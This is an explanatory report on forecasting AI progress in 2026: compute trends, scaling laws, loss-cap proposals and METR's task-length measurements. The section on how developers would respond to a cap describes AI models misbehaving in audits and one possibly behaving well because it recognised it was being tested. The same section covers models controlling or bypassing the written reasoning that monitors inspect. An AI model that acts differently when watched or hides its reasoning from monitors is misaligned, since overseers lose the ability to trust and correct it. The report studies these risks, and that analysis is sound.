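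Epoch AI also backtested its growth rate. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. The test is generous because the data used to calculate the growth rate included GPT-4. With only earlier data, the plausible rates ran from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year, which widens the forecast to between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25, a range that still includes the GPT-4 estimate. OpenAI's 2018 rate gives ten doublings over the same 34 months and a forecast of 3 × 10^26, which is 15 times Epoch AI's estimate.

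The latest figures have not changed much. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute for notable models at 4.4-fold a year since 2010. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI gives fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest known training run in that summary is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches fourfold annual growth from GPT-4.

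### The projections for December 2026

The published growth rates give very different estimates when extended to December 2026. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 110 months before that date. The system used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Starting point | Growth | Largest run in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Doubling every 3.4 months | about 10^33 |
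| AlphaGo Zero | Doubling every 6 months | 5 × 10^28 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Doubling every 10 months | 3 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4 | Fivefold a year | 8 × 10^27 |
| GPT-4 | Fourfold a year | 4 × 10^27 |

Doubling every six months is the same as growing fourfold a year. The second and last rows still differ more than tenfold because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its date.

Extrapolating at the 2018 rate gives a training run of 10^33 operations, which is impossible in practice. According to Epoch AI's summary, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the centre performs about 9 × 10^27 operations a year, so the run would take more than 100,000 years. The two runs projected from GPT-4 would take roughly five and eleven months, which is possible but would require the whole site for that time.

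### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that McCandlish also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

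The lower projection from GPT-4 is about 40 times higher than 10^26. The projection could still be right, because it concerns the largest run by any developer, while Anthropic was describing most of its own models. The company gave no figure for any single model. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same LessWrong thread that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

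The disclosure is better evidence about the link between compute and capability. If Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is about right, Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that used less than a fifth of the compute xAI had used a year earlier. Kaplan expects this to continue, and thinks methods are improving so fast that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. This is a forecast by an executive at one company, though the company's 2026 releases give it some support. The forecast also matters for the law, because American AI rules set their threshold at 10^26 operations.

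### How outsiders estimate training compute

Developers used to publish enough detail for anyone to do the arithmetic. For a language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

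OpenAI did not publish these numbers for GPT-4. The usual estimate comes from figures that the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2023: about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their maximum speed. Multiplying these gives about 2 × 10^25 operations. The later projections start from this estimate, so they depend on leaked figures.

When nothing leaks, analysts estimate training compute from a model's price. Larger models cost more to run, so analysts combine the price with guesses about the company's profit margin and how fully it uses its chips to estimate how many parameters are active for each token. They then assume how much text the developer used per parameter. Nesov had estimated this way that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's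 disclosure, Nesov changed the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which lowered the total to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

These two changes look modest individually, but together they cut the estimate by a factor of four. The number of parameters affects the estimate twice, because a smaller model also needs less training text. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an analyst who knows the chips and the number of days but guesses the wrong number format will be off by a factor of two. All these guesses tend to err in the same direction if analysts assume that a very capable model must have needed a very large training run.

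Developers and analysts may also disagree about what to count, so their totals for the same model could differ a great deal even if both count honestly. Epoch AI notes that the first stage, pretraining, once made up 90% to 99% of the total. Developers now also use a large model to teach a smaller one, or to write training data for it, and much of that computing often goes uncounted.

### Other developers and total spending

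Little is publicly known about other developers' recent models. Grok 4 remains the largest run in Epoch AI's summary, more than a year after its release. If the largest run had kept growing four- or fivefold a year, someone would have reached 4 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A secret run of that size is possible, but the largest developers do not seem to have always scaled up. In 2025, Epoch AI's researchers argued that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it was gaining more from the later stages of training.

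Nesov estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 3 × 10^26, at least six times below the trend line for that month. He expects Anthropic's next large model to need about 1.5 × 10^27. Both figures are guesses made with the same method that had just overestimated Opus. The next model's timing also depends on a decision that no one could have predicted from a trend line. On November 30 Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports.

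Computing bills have not fallen with the size of training runs. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100, or about $175 million at $2.50 an hour. Anthropic now spends that much in less than two days. A measure of single training runs therefore leaves out most of the spending, which goes to serving customers and to research, including the experiments that find better methods. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

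The total supply of computing power also limits how long the largest training runs can keep growing at their past rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of that stock rises by half each year. Starting from 1% of the stock today, the largest run would need all of it in about 11 years. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in the whole stock slows to that rate, the largest run would need all of it in less than seven years.

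## Scaling laws and proposals to limit AI by training loss

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of text it learns from and its training compute. AI developers kept paying for larger training runs partly because they could use these formulas to calculate in advance roughly how much the extra compute would improve a model. Nobody has found a similar formula for dangerous abilities, though governments would like one.

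At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

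### Three versions of the formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported experiments at OpenAI with models of many sizes. When they divided the compute C as well as possible between a larger model and more text, the results followed

loss = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

with C in FLOP. This has the same form as a learning curve, with compute in place of cumulative production, but its slope is very shallow. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

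Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. They recommended that a developer with 100 times the compute make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss can fall towards zero, where a model would predict every word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to level off before then, and calculated that their formulas for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

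Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind changed both the formula and the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of size or data can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text.

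DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The 2022 numbers put its size penalty at 0.05 and its data penalty at 0.25, so it was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. They advised developers to increase size and data in equal proportion, so that with 100 times the compute, they would train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. They attributed the older advice partly to the learning-rate schedules in the 2020 experiments, which made short training runs perform worse than they could have.

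Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI checked this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered most of the points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 40 billion parameters |
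| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | about 70 billion parameters |

The 2022 paper estimated the best model size in three ways. Only one relied on the faulty fit, and the other two pointed to about 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind still built a model of about the right size. Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that the paper's margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably used fewer than 500. One of the original researchers later explained that a badly chosen setting had made the fitting program stop too early.

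The two fits give almost the same loss for models that had already been trained, such as Gopher (1.99 and 2.00), but they put the floor at 1.69 and 1.82, which implies different amounts of remaining improvement.

Within those limits, scaling laws have forecast loss well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a 10,000th of the compute. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. But a scaling law applies to a single training method and can't predict when someone will find a better one, so a chart of loss against release date is a much less reliable basis for forecasting.

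### Sudden abilities

A developer can predict a model's loss to two decimal places before training it and still not know whether the model will be able to write a working computer virus. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text concerns any particular danger.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) made the problem look worse by collecting tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do short sums, but performance jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the jump. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, a government that watches test results may learn of one only after a developer has built a model that has it.

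Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If graders accept only a perfect answer, the score is p^10. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic mostly became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

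The reply explains the jumps, but much of the practical problem remains. Somebody growing a virus in a laboratory needs every step to work, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right way to judge danger. The smooth curve helps only if evaluators measure p in advance and know how many steps the real task has.

Later work gave some support to loss as a measure of ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same text and found that models with the same loss had similar test scores whatever their size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. But these models had not gone through reinforcement learning, which later became a major source of new abilities.

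### Amodei's testimony in 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to test whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Amodei said existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He said "a straightforward extrapolation" to the models expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they could fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

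That put the danger between July 2025 and July 2026. Developers began to report something close to it slightly earlier. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In a small trial, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that their models would meaningfully help novices.

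Tests of knowledge and tests of laboratory work produced different results. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on difficult questions about virology experiments, against 22% for expert virologists in their own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. In results published in February 2026, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, at the start of Amodei's window.

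Amodei therefore predicted well what models would know and when developers would become worried, but the evidence that models could guide a novice through all the steps was still weak. The forecast is hard to score more strictly because it concerned the risk without safeguards, and developers added them. Amodei based it on what experts had seen a few models do, not on a scaling law. The policies he asked for, such as mandatory testing and more public funding for measuring AI systems, would have been about as useful if the danger had been five years away.

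### OpenAI's 13 models

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. His argument for the measure starts from the idea that training a language model amounts to training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki holds that most of a model's intelligence comes from this training and that later methods elicit it.

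Perplexity also has practical advantages as a safety measure. It summarizes broad ability in a single number and does not saturate the way benchmarks do when models approach full marks. It could also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. 机器之心 reports that developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking results in mathematics had begun at about 0.76 and that people should expect further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He linked the mathematics results to a perplexity level only after they had appeared.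 The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. The claim about further abilities is a forecast, but "transformative" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether it has come true.

The date when OpenAI's released models would reach a loss of 0.70 depends almost entirely on which part of the trend one extends. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the published series. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, the models would reach 0.70 in about five months at the newer rate and in nearly three years at the older one.

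The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures are averages per token with no correction for the change, the early part of the series mixes two units. This mixing would not explain a break in 2026, and thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

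### Explanations for the break

If loss were closely tied to ability, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in test results. METR found no matching acceleration in its own capability index or in Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The ECI had accelerated earlier, in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score then rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and when it began to fall quickly, the ECI did not accelerate again. A forecaster using either series alone would have missed the other's turning point.

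Techkoll summarizes a possible explanation that METR researchers offered in a note on 5 December 2026. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the underlying model gets no better at predicting text. OpenAI may have relied on such improvements until 2025 and then returned to improving the underlying model, which would keep the total rate of progress fairly steady while the loss curve bent sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its usual reports.

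In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) thinks the break mostly shows OpenAI catching up. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had fixed the problem, it could apply those improvements and its unused computing power in quick succession. gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

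OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a quarter of the recent rate. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. The unreleased November model shows no sign of that, but one model is weak evidence. The catching-up explanation also fits the history of training compute, in which OpenAI's 2018 doubling time probably described a temporary burst.

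Anthropic published its own figures in December, but their units differ from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times as fast. This acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Pretraining therefore seems to have sped up at both companies in 2026, but the factor of seven is probably specific to OpenAI.

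### Same loss, different scores

Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published those figures in his reply to Pachocki. The reply compares loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

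The three Claude models have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by more than ten points. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum. A model with a low loss is almost certainly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too.

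Over longer periods, lower loss does go with higher scores. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Anthropic's unreleased November model, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Loss ranks models less reliably when they are close together. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, at 0.238 against 0.243, but scored nearly two points lower. Loss is thus a reasonable guide to large differences between models but a poor guide to small ones. Small differences matter for a cap because developers will build models that only just comply with it.

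Kaplan's comparison is a stronger argument against a limit based on loss alone than against Pachocki's proposal, which was to base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Pachocki listed four weaknesses of perplexity: it is hard to compare between developers, it does not correspond to particular dangers, it does not capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

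### How developers would respond to a cap

Developers could also deliberately raise their measured loss without weakening the finished product, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training partly towards some other objective. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a worse figure would hardly hurt sales. Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to understate, since a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about its results.

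Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give the extreme example of a developer who builds a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too. An auditor would notice this trick at once. It would be harder to judge a company that started training its models to predict several tokens at a time, which might be a way around the cap or simply a better method. Larsen and colleagues would therefore want skilled auditors who could read the training code and try to draw out hidden abilities.

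Kaplan's most contestable argument is that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe by pushing developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. If one of the thousands of tasks used in that stage rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training strengthens that behaviour. Anthropic put four recent models through the same later stages of training and scored how often they misbehaved in automated audits. The misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, and it may have behaved well for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

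OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. Monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan concedes that OpenAI's models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He answers that the models used as monitors also improve. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

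Larsen and colleagues warn that even if nobody cheated, researchers would keep finding better training methods that the cap stopped them from using in full. If a government or an industry agreement later relaxed the cap, or one company broke it, models could improve very quickly. Someone might also steal the unused methods. The cap would still delay progress, and they think the delay is worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the delay prevents. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, in which case a cap on loss would not hold progress back for long.

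Some supporters of a cap on training loss believe AI development should slow down now because neither safety methods nor security is adequate. They need the cap only to slow development somewhat, so their support hardly depends on the disputed link between loss and ability. Pachocki's limits require a closer link because they are supposed to match what developers can safely monitor.

Despite their differences, Kaplan and Pachocki both want shared measures and oppose letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning. He also considers it a much better guide to ability than total training compute, because better methods have driven most of the recent gains.

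Kaplan would base the limits on a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which loss misses, but developers would have the index score only after finishing a model, whereas they can measure loss during pretraining. The index also depends on benchmarks that saturate as models improve, a problem that perplexity avoids.

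## The length of tasks AI can finish

METR tests whether AI models can finish a piece of work, which training compute and loss do not measure. It gives models software tasks that skilled people have already completed while being timed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and the trend has become one of the most quoted in AI.

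### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30. Software scores all the answers.

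METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found this length to be four to six times shorter than h, which puts β at roughly 0.86. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, so on that curve it would finish 80% of 22-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour ones.

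Task length is measured by how long a human takes, and a model that succeeds usually works several times faster. A model with a 50% success rate at a given length may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

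### From seven months to four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from GPT-2 to o3 in April 2025, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The newest models were above this trend, and those released since 2024 suggested a doubling every 143 days.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, increasing the total to 228 and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The old and new estimates used mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty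 from the old ones, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
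| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January estimates. The last row is an estimate made after METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure in March. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

METR's next full update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

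### Checking the forecasts

The earlier lines can be extended to November 2026 and compared with that working week, or about 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 110 minutes | 207 days (since 2019) | 13 hours |
| o3, 110 minutes | 143 days (2024 models) | 31 hours |
| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 196 days (since 2019) | 19 hours |
| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days (since 2023) | 37 hours |
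| Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 89 days (since 2024) | about 90 hours |

The long-run rate, which was based on the most data, gave forecasts that were too low by a factor of two or three. The steepest rate, which was based on the shortest period, gave forecasts that were too high by a factor of more than two. The rate since 2023 came closest, but this may be luck, because 40 hours is a round number measured on a changed set of tasks.

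In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure is close to the top of the range she gave, which makes it a moderate surprise. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. No slowdown was obvious by November.

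Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend line to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and projected that AI would reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings. AI would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 at the recent rate, or in early 2028 at the old seven-month rate, and both dates are earlier than the original range.

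### *AI 2027* and the case for slowing down

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called the METR chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development, and they name Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates.

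The best-known forecast built on the trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all programming to far surpassing human ability during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

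The accuracy of the time-horizon forecasts depends on which one is used for comparison. Horizons at 80% success were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on its published graph, which contained an error.

Their forecasts then moved several times:

- **April 2026.** Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute this mainly to METR's data. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and also lowered the 80% horizon such an AI would need from three years to one.
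- **August 2026.** The dates barely changed but the method did. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. It added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.
- **November 2026.** All of the forecasters now expected an AI researcher better than any human team to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

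The April change shows how much such a date depends on judgement. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, cutting the required horizon from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months, even with no new measurements of any model.

The November change hardly used time horizons. Its biggest source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large effect by then below 4%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders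 can't check the estimate behind this revision. The group used the revision to call for an urgent pause or slowdown.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then proposed several. The simplest is a temporary halt to making the best models more capable. Another would make companies use, for example, 70% of their compute for serving customers and 25% for published safety work. Officials would adjust those shares using a measure such as Epoch AI's capabilities index. A third would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. With horizons doubling every four months, a nine-month-old model would have about a fifth of the newest model's horizon.

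These proposals use the trend as a reason to act quickly, but none writes a time horizon into law. The case for acting quickly depends little on whether AI becomes able to finish month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028, because a law that took two years to pass would miss both dates.

### Too few long tasks

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The thin data explain the very wide range for Opus 4.6. Once a model can do most of the hardest tasks, the upper limit of the estimate rises sharply because the model fails too few tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result from 14.5 hours, the figure before the March correction, to 8 or 20. Longer tasks help, but they are expensive.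 At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

METR's defence is that the slope is more reliable than any single point. If a set of tasks happens to be easy, every model's horizon rises together and the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for errors in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, those tasks would look too short and the doubling time would also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

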